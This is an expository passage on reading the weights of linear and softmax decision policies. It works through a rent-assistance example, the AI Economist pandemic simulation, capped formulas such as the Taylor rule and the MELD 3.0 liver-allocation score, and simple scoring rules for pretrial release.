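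Summaries of a policy can blur the difference between a hard rule and a softmax policy. Dispoto and colleagues define a policy as a distribution over actions, but they summarize what their program learned as a hard rule to buy if demand is larger and sell short if supply is larger. The hard rule is easier to understand, but it omits how often the softmax version would choose a different action.

If the office takes the highest-scoring action, a reviewer with the features and weights can rerun the calculation and should get the same action, apart from ties. If the office draws at random, the reviewer can reproduce the probabilities, but a new draw for our tenant would match the original action only about 39 percent of the time ($0.15^2 + 0.36^2 + 0.49^2$), so a mismatch wouldn't be evidence of an error. Two tenants with this same file would also get different actions about 61 percent of the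 time, and a reviewer couldn't explain the difference from the weights.

To make a random decision repeatable, the office has to record the random number used to make it. Suppose its software divides the range from 0 to 1 among the actions, with payment up to 0.15, a request for documents from there to 0.51 and a referral above that, and then picks a random number in that range. If the number is 0.48, the tenant gets a request for documents, and a reviewer who has the number can confirm that result.

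The record can also help with an appeal. Suppose the clerk should have entered three months of arrears. The segments would then end at 0.15 and 0.43, and the same number, 0.48, would give a referral. But this result depends on the order of the segments. If requests came first, payments second and referrals third, a tenant whose number was 0.30 would have received a request for documents before the correction and a payment after it. Both orders give the same probabilities, so an office that wants to say what would have happened without the error must also fix the order in advance.

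### How a probability responds to a feature

To find how much a probability changes with a feature, start from its logarithm:

$$\log p_j = s_j - \log \sum_k e^{s_k}$$

When feature $i$ rises slightly, the first term changes at the rate $w_{ji}$. The second changes at the rate $\sum_k p_k w_{ki}$, which is the average of the feature's weights across actions, with each weight counted in proportion to the action's current probability. Call this average $\bar{w}_i$. Since the rate of change of a logarithm is the rate of change of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, multiplying through by $p_j$ gives the marginal effect:

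$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial x_i} = p_j\,(w_{ji} - \bar{w}_i)$$

So an action becomes more likely only if its weight is above the current average. For our tenant the average arrears weight is 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.2 + 0.49 × 0.6, or about 0.44. The marginal effects are:

- pay now: 0.15 × (0.5 − 0.44) ≈ +0.01
- ask for documents: 0.36 × (0.2 − 0.44) ≈ −0.09
- refer to a caseworker: 0.49 × (0.6 − 0.44) ≈ +0.08

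These rates add up to zero because the probabilities always add up to one, and they apply only to a very small change. For a whole extra month, we recompute the scores, which become 1.0, 1.6 and 2.3 and give probabilities of 0.15, 0.28 and 0.57. The probability of a request for documents falls from 0.36 to 0.28, even though arrears have a positive weight in its score.

The direction can differ between tenants under the same rule. Payment has an arrears weight of 0.5, which is above the average of 0.44 for our tenant. As arrears grow, referrals become more likely and pull the average toward 0.6. With the other features held at their current values, the average passes 0.5 at about four months. More arrears make payment slightly more likely up to that point and less likely after it. At ten months the chance of payment is 12 percent. Whether more arrears make payment more likely therefore depends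 on the tenant's other features as well as on all three arrears weights.

The software documentation *Multinomial regression tables*, on R-universe, warns that a coefficient's sign may differ from the direction of its effect on a probability. Germán Rodríguez gives an example using real data on whether people were in school, at home or at work. With school as the reference, the coefficient for being black in the equation for work is 0.311, so the odds of working rather than being in school are 37 percent higher for black people than for others with the same education and work experience. He writes that a common mistake is to conclude that black people are more likely to work. In fact, the model's average probability of working was 73 percent with everyone coded as black and 77 percent with everyone coded as not black. It was lower with everyone coded as black because the probability of being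 at home was higher, at 23 percent compared with 17 percent, and this increase was larger than the decrease in the probability of being in school. The 0.311 is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from −0.24 to 0.86, but even a precise estimate could mislead a reader in the same way.

If only one action's score changes, there is an exact formula that doesn't need the other scores. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) uses this kind of update for a model of how people form and drop social ties. For a score that rises by $\Delta$, the change in the action's probability is

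$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(e^{\Delta}-1)}{1 + p\,(e^{\Delta}-1)}$$

Suppose the rent office adds 0.5 to the intercept for asking for documents. The probability of a request rises from 0.36 to 0.48 for our tenant, but only from 0.02 to 0.03 for another. The factor $p(1-p)$ explains most of the difference. It peaks at 0.25 when the action's probability is 0.5, and is nearly zero when that probability is close to 0 or 1. In a two-action policy, a feature can therefore change the probability at a rate of at most a quarter of its coefficient's size.

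### Adding a near-duplicate action

The odds of one action against another depend only on their two scores. For our tenant, a referral is 3.3 times as likely as a payment whether or not the office can also ask for documents. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed this property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, as an axiom of choice in 1959.

Suppose the office used to ask for documents by letter and now adds the option of asking by text message, with the same formula. Our tenant's probabilities change as follows:

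| Action | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay now | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Ask by letter | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Ask by text message | (not available) | 0.27 |
| Refer to a caseworker | 0.49 | 0.36 |

The chance of getting some request for documents has risen from 36 to 53 percent, and the chances of money and of a caseworker have each fallen by about a quarter. The old coefficients have not changed, so an auditor who compared the two published tables would find only one new column. If the office instead chose the action with the highest score, our tenant would still get a referral.

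Transport researchers illustrate this problem with a traveler who is equally likely to go by car or by blue bus. If the bus company adds red buses that differ only in color, softmax gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the car's share drops from a half to a third. According to TU Berlin's notes, the assumption is too strong in many cases. A common fix, taught in Bierlaire's *Nested logit*, is to group similar alternatives. The office could first choose among paying, asking and referring, and then choose between a letter and a text message.

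Data can refute independence as a claim about how travelers behave, but an agency's softmax policy has this property by design, and the agency may not want it. The office could keep its old probabilities by subtracting $\log 2$, or about 0.69, from the intercept for each of the two kinds of request. An intercept in a softmax policy therefore depends partly on how finely the list of actions is divided.

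### The AI Economist's pandemic policy

In 2021, Trott and colleagues at Salesforce Research made one of the more ambitious attempts at a learned policy that people can read through its softmax weights. They extended the AI Economist, a framework that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for a reward) to design economic policy in simulation. They fitted a simulation of the Covid-19 pandemic in the United States to real data. In it, 51 agents, one for each state and the District of Columbia, set the strictness of public health measures, and a federal agent set subsidies.

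Each state agent chose among ten levels of stringency, an index that summarizes measures such as closures and limits on movement. The researchers used what they called a log-linear policy, which is softmax applied to linear scores. All 51 agents had the same matrix of weights, with a row for each level and a column for each input, but every state had its own intercepts. For state $n$, the probability of level $k$ is

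$$p_{n,k} \propto e^{\,b_{n,k} + w_k^\top x_n}$$

where $x_n$ holds the state's current data. A difference in intercepts can make one state stricter than another with identical data, while a change in the data shifts the log-odds between any two levels by the same amount everywhere. As *Large Legislative Models* (2024) describes the framework, the policymaker samples its actions, so the weights determine probabilities and not a fixed level for each situation.

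The researchers interpreted the weights after averaging them over ten training runs. They reported that well-performing policies responded strongly to changes in recovery and vaccination rates and also relied on elapsed time. In the simulation, the learned policies improved a federal measure of welfare, which combined health and economic outcomes, by 4.7 percent over the policies governments had actually followed.

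How well does the reading of the weights hold up? Because of the invariance, no single entry in the matrix means anything. A large weight on vaccinations at level 2 has no effect if the weight is equally large at the other nine levels. What matters is how the weights vary from level to level, and here the ordering of the levels helps. Let $K$ be the level that a state draws. Applying the marginal effect to the average level gives

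$$\frac{\partial\, E[K]}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k k\,p_k\,(w_{ki} - \bar{w}_i) = \mathrm{Cov}(K, w_{Ki})$$

The response equals the covariance between the levels and their weights, calculated with the state's current probabilities. Adding a constant to all ten weights leaves the covariance unchanged. If the weights on vaccinations fall steadily from level 1 to level 10, the covariance is negative for any set of probabilities, so more vaccinations lower the average stringency in every state.

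If the weights go up and down from one level to the next, the same matrix can produce opposite responses in different states. Suppose there were only three levels, with vaccination weights of 2, 0 and 1. As vaccinations rose, a state almost evenly split between levels 1 and 2 would relax its measures, while a state split between levels 2 and 3 would tighten them. Since each state had its own intercepts, this could happen even if the two states had identical data. An auditor should check that each column of the matrix rises or falls steadily before accepting a statement such as "the policy relaxes when vaccinations rise".

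Even with a steady column, the size of the response varies by state. Suppose a one-unit rise in a feature adds 1 to the log-odds of one level against another. If only these two levels are in play and a state has a 50 percent chance of each, the probability of the first level initially rises at a rate of 0.25 per unit. For a state already at 95 percent, the rate is about 0.05. A claim that states "respond strongly" to a feature therefore depends on their situations as well as on the shared weights.

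Averaging weights across runs respects the invariance, because adding a constant to all of one run's weights shifts the average equally at every level and leaves the differences unchanged. But an average can hide disagreement between runs. If a feature adds 4 to the log-odds of strict measures in five runs and subtracts 4 in the other five, it seems to have no effect when the weights are averaged, although it strongly affects all ten policies. The spread of the differences across runs would reveal this, but the spread of the raw weights might not, since two runs with the same policy can have very different raw weights.

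The averaged matrix also may not behave like the individual runs. Suppose the log-odds of strict measures are 4 in one run and 0 in another. The two policies would choose strict measures 98 and 50 percent of the time, which averages to 74 percent, but a policy with the averaged log-odds of 2 would choose them 88 percent of the time. Reviewing what a particular trained policy would do requires that policy's own weights and intercepts.

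The reliance on elapsed time is the best evidence in the study that readable weights are useful. A policy that tightens or loosens because a certain number of days have passed would do the same in an outbreak that grew twice as fast, and someone who sees this in the weights knows what to test next. Recoveries, vaccinations and elapsed time all increased during the pandemic, so training could have divided weight among them in several ways with similar results, as with the two reports of arrears. The vaccination weights still describe how the policy responds to vaccinations, but they are weaker evidence that vaccinations were the right thing to react to.

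We can't settle that from the 4.7 percent either, because that figure depends on the simulation correctly modeling how people, jobs and infections respond to stringency. Salesforce's *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist*, a post that accompanied the paper, calls the work a proof of concept and says that neither the simulations nor the insights from them are designed to inform real policy. The company commissioned a human rights assessment from Business for Social Responsibility, which warned that a simulation gives "a veneer of precision and objectivity" and that people may over-rely on it. A table of coefficients with decimal places could plausibly have the same effect. Salesforce kept interactive features out of its public demonstration and required people to identify themselves and accept a code of conduct before getting the simulation code.

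The choice of ten levels also made the weights harder to read than necessary. Softmax treats levels 4 and 5 as no more alike than levels 1 and 10, so each feature has nine separate slopes, and splitting one level into two nearly identical ones would increase its total probability. For ordered outcomes, the R-universe documentation describes an alternative with a single slope per feature, which assumes that the feature acts the same way across the whole scale. A reader could then see from one number whether vaccinations push a policy toward strictness. This restriction might have reduced welfare in the simulation, and it would have ruled out responses that change direction between levels.

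The study's code repository, Salesforce's *Foundation + AI Economist*, has been read-only since November 2023, and some later researchers have replaced the trained policy with a large language model. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language-model planner observes a simulated population and proposes tax schedules, starting from the current US brackets. *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) returns to the pandemic, again only in simulation, with one agent per state. The agents exchange information and decide how to spread travel from other states over the coming weeks.

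These agents have no table of weights from features to actions, so Shi and colleagues explain the policies by showing the reasoning that the agents wrote out and by estimating Shapley values for the choice to restrict travel most heavily in the early weeks. The number of recovered people in the destination state had a large estimated contribution, 0.074 for Mississippi and 0.096 for Texas, compared with 0.026 and 0.014 for the volume of incoming travel. A reader can learn from these explanations which inputs tended to matter, but can't use them to recompute a decision. Anyone with the weights, intercepts and inputs of one of the 2021 policies could recompute the probability of every level for every state.

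## Setting an amount: linear rules with limits

When a policy sets an amount, its coefficients are in units that people can use directly. The rent office's grant formula adds 200 dollars for each month of arrears, whereas the 0.6 in its referral score affects a tenant's chances only after softmax. But most amounts have limits, and the coefficients take effect only between them. Write $z = b + w^\top x$ for the weighted sum, $L$ for the floor and $U$ for the cap. The clipped rule then has three regions:

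$$a(x)=\begin{cases} L & \text{if } z \le L\\ z & \text{if } L < z < U\\ U & \text{if } z \ge U \end{cases}$$

The middle region is the active range. If the sum stays in this range, raising a feature by one unit changes the amount by exactly that feature's coefficient, for every tenant. Softmax weights don't correspond to a fixed change in probability in this way. Beyond either limit, a small change in any feature has no effect on the amount.

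The grant is $100 + 200x_1 + 150x_2 - 100x_3$, with a floor of 0 and a cap of 600. Here is what it pays four tenants, each with one document missing:

| Months of arrears | Eviction notice | Weighted sum | Grant | Cost of a second missing document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | 550 | 550 | 100 |
| 3 | yes | 750 | 600 | 0 |
| 4 | yes | 950 | 600 | 0 |
| 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For our usual tenant, in the first row, a third month of arrears adds 50 dollars to the grant instead of 200, because the grant reaches the cap. With four months of arrears, a missing document doesn't reduce the grant, although its coefficient is −100. This tenant could be missing four documents and still get 600 dollars, but a fifth would reduce the grant by 50. The tenant in the last row is exactly at the floor, so a second missing document wouldn't change the grant, but supplying the first would add the full 100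 dollars.

Individual decisions are also harder to explain at the cap. For the tenant who is four months behind, the intercept and the contributions measured from zero add up to 950, but the office pays 600. It would need a further convention to divide the 600 among the features.

### Limits on inputs, and rounding

The office could have limited an input instead. Suppose it counted at most two months of arrears and did not cap the grant. The tenant who is four months behind would then get 550 dollars, and a second missing document would again reduce the grant by 100 dollars. A cap on the output switches off every coefficient for the people who reach it, while a cap on an input switches off only that input's coefficient. Readers therefore need to know where in the calculation a formula's limits apply.

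Rounding can also erase small changes. If the office rounded grants to the nearest 100 dollars, sums of 510 and 540 would both give 500, while 560 would give 600. Most small changes would have no effect, and a few would move the grant by 100. Across many tenants with evenly spread sums, these effects balance out, so adding 20 dollars to every sum raises the average grant by 20. The effects of clipping don't balance out, because everyone beyond the cap gets nothing from the increase.

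### How many people are at each limit

The average marginal effect of a feature across a population is its coefficient times the share of people in the active range:

$$E\!\left[\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}\right] = w_i \, P(L < z < U)$$

Suppose that 10 percent of tenants in one district are at the cap, compared with 60 percent in another, and nobody is at the floor. One more missing document then lowers the average grant by roughly 90 dollars in the first district and 40 in the second. These figures are rough because the missing document also lowers the grants of tenants whose uncapped amount is less than 100 dollars above the cap. An auditor could make the same comparison between men and women, or between tenants with and without a disability. An auditor who knows only the coefficient of −100 can't tell whether the penalty falls mostly on one group, so the office should also publish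 the share of cases at each limit, overall and by group.

The limits are policy choices, just as the weights are. Lowering the cap from 600 to 500 would take 50 dollars from our usual tenant, 100 from everyone at the cap, and nothing from tenants who get less than 500. Raising the weight on an eviction notice from 150 to 250 would give nothing more to tenants already at the cap, even though it would appear to help those in most danger. Someone who compared only the coefficients before and after each change would miss the lower cap and overestimate the effect of the higher weight.

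### What capped cases can't teach

Suppose an auditor wants to work out the formula from a file of past grants. From a grant at the cap of 600, the auditor can tell only that the weighted sum was at least 600, which is true whether the weight on arrears is 200 or 300. If every grant in the file is at the cap, any coefficients that bring all the sums to at least 600 will fit perfectly.

A mixture of capped and uncapped cases can mislead an analyst who overlooks the cap. Suppose five tenants with an eviction notice and a complete file are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 months behind, and receive grants of 250, 450, 600, 600 and 600 dollars. An ordinary regression line through these points has a slope of 85 dollars per month, less than half the true 200. Statisticians call values like the last three censored, and methods such as the Tobit model treat each 600 as "600 or more". These methods still get most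 of their information about the slope from cases in the active range, so they help little when there are very few such cases.

The same gap in information can stop a policy from learning. Many training methods follow the gradient, which means that they adjust each weight according to how much a small change in it would improve some measure of success $J$. For a single case,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i} = J'(a)\cdot \mathbf{1}[L < z < U]\cdot x_i$$

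where the middle factor is 1 in the active range and 0 outside it. Suppose training starts from weights that give every simulated tenant 600 dollars, although 400 would produce better results. The first factor favors a smaller grant, but the middle factor makes the product zero, so the weights never move. The random search that Mania and colleagues used on simulated robots would have the same problem here if its nudges were too small to bring any tenant below the cap.

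Designers can avoid this by starting with weights that keep most cases within the limits, or by training with a smooth S-shaped curve and replacing it with the clipped line afterward. Otherwise, a coefficient in the finished policy may be little more than its starting value. It would still correctly describe the policy's rule, but readers shouldn't treat it as something learned in training.

### The Taylor rule

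Central banks set an amount when they choose a short-term interest rate. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed a formula for the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the US Federal Reserve steers:

$$r = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p - 2) + 2$$

Here $p$ is inflation over the previous four quarters and $y$ is the percentage by which real output is above its trend. If inflation is at its target of 2 percent and output is on trend, the rate is 4 percent.

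Inflation appears twice, so a reader who picked out the 0.5 in front of $(p - 2)$ would get the response to inflation badly wrong. Collecting the terms gives

$$r = 1 + 1.5p + 0.5y$$

and each extra point of inflation raises the rate by 1.5 points. Economists care about whether this coefficient exceeds one because what matters to borrowers is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after subtracting the inflation they expect. Suppose that inflation rises by one point and people expect it to last. With a coefficient of 1.5, the real rate rises by half a point, which discourages borrowing and spending and so works against the inflation. With a coefficient of 0.8, the bank would still be raising its rate, but the real rate would fall by 0.2 points and encourage more spending. A positive sign is therefore not enough to show that a bank is resisting inflation.

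Taylor chose round numbers, including the 1.5, to make discussion easy rather than estimating them. He wrote that researchers had begun to agree on the form of such rules and the signs of the coefficients but not on their sizes. His simulations of seven large economies supported responding to both prices and output but did not show which should get more weight. The formula still came close to the actual federal funds rate from 1987 to 1992. The main exception was in 1987, when the Federal Reserve cut rates after the stock market crash.

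Taylor wanted to allow exceptions of this kind. In his view, operating a policy rule "requires judgment and cannot be done by computer", because someone has to decide, for example, whether a rise in prices is temporary. Estimating the features also takes judgment. If a bank overestimates trend output by 2 percent, $y$ is about 2 points too low and the formula gives a rate about 1 point too low. The coefficients of a rule used this way don't determine every decision, so an outsider could use them to ask a central bank why it departed from the rule, but not to show that it made a mistake.

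The formula has no floor, but interest rates do. People can hold cash, which pays zero, so they won't accept a rate far below that. (Some central banks have gone slightly negative, since storing large amounts of cash is expensive.) Suppose output is 6 percent below trend and inflation falls from 1 percent to 0:

| | Inflation of 1 percent | Inflation of 0 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Rate from the formula | −0.5 | −2.0 |
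| Rate with a floor of 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real rate without the floor | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Real rate with the floor | −1.0 | 0 |

Without the floor, the real rate would fall by half a point and support a weak economy, but with the floor it rises by one point. The rule's written coefficient is still 1.5, but the bank's actual response to inflation is zero, and it must be above one for the real rate to fall when inflation falls.

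The floor also makes the coefficients hard to estimate from data. The Federal Reserve kept its target range at 0 to 0.25 percent from December 2008 to December 2015. An analyst who used only those seven years would find almost no response to inflation or output, regardless of how the bank would have responded without the floor.

### MELD: weights on logarithms

Since 2002, the United States has ranked most candidates for a liver transplant by the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, a score that predicts the risk of dying within 90 days on the waiting list. Blood type, waiting time and distance from the donor hospital also affect a candidate's place. In the version that QxMD's *MELD Score* gives for clinicians, the original formula amounts to

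$$9.57\ln(\text{creatinine}) + 3.78\ln(\text{bilirubin}) + 11.20\ln(\text{INR}) + 6.43$$

rounded to a whole number. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver removes, and the INR measures how slowly blood clots. A revision in 2016 added sodium. The current version, MELD 3.0, took effect in July 2023. Cafarella (2022), in *Improving Liver Allocation*, a briefing for the board of the national transplant network, gives its formula:

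$$\begin{aligned} &6 + 1.33\,(\text{if female}) + 9.09\ln(\text{INR})\\ &+ 4.56\ln(\text{bilirubin}) + 0.82\,(137-\text{sodium}) - 0.24\,(137-\text{sodium})\ln(\text{bilirubin})\\ &+ 11.14\ln(\text{creatinine}) + 1.85\,(3.5-\text{albumin}) - 1.83\,(3.5-\text{albumin})\ln(\text{creatinine}) \end{aligned}$$

Albumin is a protein that the liver makes, so a low value is a bad sign. A woman with a bilirubin of 3.0, an INR of 1.5, a creatinine of 1.5, a sodium of 133 and an albumin of 3.0 has a sum of 23.3, which rounds to a score of 23. A man with the same results has a sum of 22.0 and a score of 22. Because of rounding, the 1.33 adds one point to some women's scores and two points to others'.

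The rule is linear in the logarithm of creatinine, so the 11.14 is not the number of points added per mg/dL. With normal albumin, each doubling of creatinine adds 7.7 points and each 10 percent increase adds about 1.1. Going from 1 to 2 mg/dL therefore adds 7.7 points, while going from 2 to 3 adds only 4.5. Many countries measure creatinine in micromoles per liter, which multiplies every value by about 88. Because of the logarithm, switching to those units would leave the coefficient at 11.14, but it would change the intercept and the limits on creatinine. It would also change the albumin coefficient from 1.85 to about 10, because the formula also multiplies albumin by the logarithm of creatinine.

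The products are harder to interpret. The effect of albumin depends on creatinine, because each unit of albumin below 3.5 adds $1.85 - 1.83\ln(\text{creatinine})$ points. At a creatinine of 1, the lowest albumin the formula counts adds 3.7 points. At 2.5 it adds 0.3, and at 3 it subtracts 0.3, so a worse albumin result slightly lowers the patient's priority. Someone who read only the 1.85 would not expect this reversal, although rounding will usually hide it.

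Doctors can give patients albumin, and commenters, including the American Society of Transplantation, worried that some might withhold it to keep a patient's score high. According to Cafarella, the patients who need albumin usually also have high creatinine. A term in the formula reduces albumin's effect when creatinine is high, so withholding albumin would raise their scores only slightly.

### MELD's limits

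MELD 3.0 limits nearly all of its inputs. Bilirubin, INR and creatinine values below 1 count as 1, which makes their logarithms zero. The score limits sodium to between 125 and 137, and albumin to between 1.5 and 3.5. These input limits alone keep the score from falling below 6 for men and 7.33 for women.

Creatinine also has a cap, which the new version lowered from 4 to 3 while raising the coefficient from 9.57 to 11.14. For a patient with normal sodium and albumin and a creatinine of 2, creatinine now adds 7.7 points instead of 6.6. But the most it can add has fallen from 13.3 points to 12.2, and patients with values above about 3.6 get fewer points for it than before. A reader who compared only the coefficients would conclude that creatinine had become more important and would miss the drop at high values.

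The developers chose 3 partly because of the shape of the relationship between creatinine and mortality and partly for clinical reasons. High creatinine increasingly reflects chronic kidney disease from diabetes or high blood pressure rather than the sudden kidney failure that the original score captured. Critics had also argued that creatinine's weight gave an unfair advantage to candidates for a combined liver and kidney transplant. Patients who have had at least two dialysis sessions in the past week get the maximum of 3 whatever their blood test shows.

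The published MELD 3.0 had no upper limit on the score. The transplant network's liver committee added a cap of 40 for consistency with the existing system. A woman who would reach 40 without her 1.33 added points gains nothing from them, and a higher bilirubin or INR can't move her ahead of anyone else. Kwong, Lake and colleagues found in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* that 5.8 percent of adults on the waiting list had laboratory scores of 40 or more in 2024, as did 9.5 percent of those who received a transplant. An auditor would need these shares by sex, and preferably the scores before the cap is applied, to learn how often the cap cancels the added points for women.

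It isn't always obvious whether a dataset contains clipped scores. Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026) write in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* that their candidates' scores ranged from 6 to 40 because of the cap, but their table of patient characteristics lists a maximum score of 82.

### The 1.33 points for women

Muscle produces creatinine, and women on average have less muscle. A woman tends to have lower creatinine than a man whose kidneys work equally well, so the older scores underestimated her risk. Cafarella cites research that estimated the disadvantage at 1 to 2.4 points. The 1.33 is a real case of a coefficient on sex correcting another feature, as in the disease-marker example.

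The correction is rough because the cause is muscle mass, not sex. The committee rejected muscle mass because measurements of it are neither widely available nor objective. It chose sex over height because the score is about the risk of dying, and it concluded that sex was more closely associated with that risk, while height was more closely associated with the chance of getting a transplant. Some commenters objected that muscular women would gain points they didn't need and men with little muscle would get none.

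The rule in use also differs slightly from "if female". All candidates who register between the ages of 12 and 17 get the 1.33 points, including boys, because the committee saw no evidence of a gap between the sexes at that age. For adults, the rule uses a separate field for sex "for the purposes of adult MELD calculation", which can differ from sex at birth, for instance if a candidate takes hormone therapy.

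The committee's analysts had fitted six alternatives to MELD 3.0 with different combinations of sodium, albumin, sex and height. Those that included sex performed about as well as MELD 3.0, but the committee preferred MELD 3.0 because its scores would look familiar to clinicians. The developers had rescaled the formula to keep a minimum of 6 and put the 80th percentile at 28. The coefficient of 1.33 is therefore in points on that scale, and a reader can't convert it into a risk of death without the rest of the model.

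Women's access to transplants improved after the change. *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report* (Plasencia, 2025) compared the year before with the year after. Among patients who left the waiting list, the share who left because they received a liver from a deceased donor rose from 59.5 to 65.8 percent for women and from 65.1 to 67.7 percent for men. After the change, women's transplant rate was slightly higher than men's.

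It is less clear whether the improvement lasted. In *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0*, Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025) followed about 60,000 candidates and measured how women's odds of a transplant changed relative to men's, which helps separate the policy's effect from anything that affected both sexes equally. The ratio of women's change to men's was 1.36 when the policy began and 1.18 three months later, but the model's estimate had fallen to 0.81 by September 2024, which would mean that women had lost more than they had gained. The raw rates for 2024 look better. Kwong and colleagues report 108.8 transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting for women and 111.8 for men.

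The evidence on deaths is weaker still. The most favorable numbers come from a press release by the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases, *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women* (2024). Among newly registered women, the share who died or became too sick for a transplant within 90 days fell from 14.4 to 9.1 percent, while the share among men fell from 9.9 to 7.7 percent. The lead researcher, Allison Kwong, had helped develop MELD 3.0. Plasencia, who counted everyone waiting and not just new registrations, found no statistically significant change in the rate of removal for death or being too sick. In 2024, women still died on the waiting list at a higher rate than men (15.0 versus 12.4 deaths per 100 patient-years).

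Di Napoli and colleagues go further and call MELD 3.0 a failure at closing the survival gap. Their numbers don't support such a firm conclusion. Survival at 180 days was 92.9 percent for women and 93.9 percent for men before the change, and 92.3 and 92.8 percent after it. The gap narrowed, but only because men's survival fell more than women's. They also describe their two comparison periods as 443 days each, but the dates they give span about 324 and 417 days.

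None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the 1.33, because the new weights, the lower creatinine cap and the albumin terms all took effect on the same day. The supply of usable livers was also growing quickly as hospitals adopted machines that preserve them better. The committee's simulations had predicted roughly what happened, with similar transplant rates for men and women and possibly no change in deaths.

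Part of the remaining difference in access between men and women comes from body size, since a small patient can't receive a large liver. When Tanaka and colleagues adjusted for height, the difference in transplant rates disappeared. Height has no coefficient in MELD 3.0, so an auditor who read only the formula would have no reason to check it.

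## What linear policies give up, and linear approximations of complex policies

A plain weighted sum can't make the effect of one feature depend on the value of another. MELD 3.0 allows this by including products of features, which make the formula harder to read. An agency that leaves out such products gets a simpler rule but may lose accuracy, though the loss is small for many prediction problems.

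### Weights that nobody optimized

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) calls a linear model proper if its weights are chosen to best predict the outcome. The weights in an improper model come from somewhere else, such as intuition or equal weighting of every feature. His main example uses 111 graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty later rated on a five-point scale. The features were test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college.

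| Method | Correlation with later ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee's own ratings | 0.19 |
| Regression weights, tested on new cases | 0.38 |
| Equal weights on standardized features | 0.48 |

The committee's figure is rough because it comes from only 23 students, as the committee had changed its rating scale over the years. Equal weights can predict better than regression weights because regression also fits chance patterns in the data. Dawes's rule of thumb is that an analyst needs 15 to 20 cases per feature before regression does better than equal weights on new cases.

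Improper models still depend on people to choose the features and to know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. In a study that Dawes cites, doctors coded details of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the details the same doctors had coded did predict survival. Dawes concludes that people are good at selecting and coding information but bad at combining it.

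If equal weights predict about as well as fitted ones, an agency can't defend a particular weight, such as Santa Clara County's 2.8 points for a debt, by citing its rule's accuracy.

### Select, regress and round

Jung and colleagues have a method for building rules that people can apply in their heads. The designer first sets a maximum number of features, $k$, and a maximum size for the weights, $M$. The method then has three steps:

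1. Select: starting with no features, add one at a time, each time choosing the feature that most improves a standard measure of fit, until there are $k$.
2. Regress: fit a logistic regression on these features, with a penalty on large coefficients (the lasso) that can set some of them to zero.
3. Round: rescale the coefficients $\beta_j$ so that the largest has size $M$, and round each to a whole number:

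$$w_j = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{M\beta_j}{\max_i |\beta_i|}\right)$$

With $M = 3$, coefficients of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.2 become 3, 1.8 and 0.4, which round to 3, 2 and 0. The third feature drops out of the published rule even though it had a small effect in the regression, so its absence doesn't show that it is unrelated to the outcome.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on 21 public data sets, with tasks such as recognizing poisonous mushrooms and bad credit risks. They measured each model's AUC, which is how often it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Rules with at most five features and weights from −3 to 3 averaged 87 percent. Logistic regressions with all the features, about 20 on average, did about the same. Random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, reached 92 percent. Since the full regressions did no better than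 the short rules, most of the five-point gap between the rules and the forests seems to come from the linear form rather than from rounding weights or dropping features.

The researchers included only tasks that a person could plausibly learn from the given features and left out image recognition, so the gap could be much larger on other tasks.

To explain why rough weights work, they treat the shortcuts as random noise added to the full model's scores. Let $\gamma$ be the variance of this noise divided by the variance of the full scores among cases with the same outcome. If both are normally distributed, then

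$$\text{AUC}_{\text{simple}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_{\text{full}})}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Across the 21 data sets $\gamma$ averaged 0.22, which would lower an AUC of 90 percent only to about 88. Individual risk estimates suffer more. The simple rules' probabilities differed from those of the full lasso model by about 6 percentage points on average, which is enough to change the decision for someone near a threshold.

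### A two-feature rule for pretrial release

For a more detailed test, Jung and colleagues used 165,000 nonviolent cases from a large urban prosecutor's office. Judges had released 69 percent of the defendants without bail, and 13 percent of all defendants later missed a court date. The first five-feature rule gave 3 points for unstable housing and also gave or took away points for the type of defense attorney. The researchers worried that the housing points could hurt poorer defendants. After talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, they kept only two features:

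| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or older | 0 | | |

The rule releases anyone who scores below 3.5. A 25-year-old who has missed one court date scores 4 and has to post bail, while a 40-year-old with the same record scores 3 and is released. Jung and colleagues estimate that this rule would release 79 percent of defendants and that 13.0 percent would miss a court date, compared with 13.3 percent under the judges. The rule did nearly as well as a random forest that used all 64 features.

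These are estimates because nobody observed what the defendants who had to post bail would have done if judges had released them. The researchers filled in the missing outcomes with a model, which could be wrong if judges reacted to something the records omit, such as a defendant's manner in court. To see how much this could matter, they assumed a hidden trait that doubles the odds of release and also doubles or halves the odds of missing court. This typically changed the estimated rate of missed court dates by half a percentage point, and tripling the odds instead changed it by about one point. The finding that judges could release many more people with a similar rate of missed dates still holds under these assumptions, but the improvement from 13.3 to 13.0 percent is too small to rely on.

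### Where a weighted sum must fail

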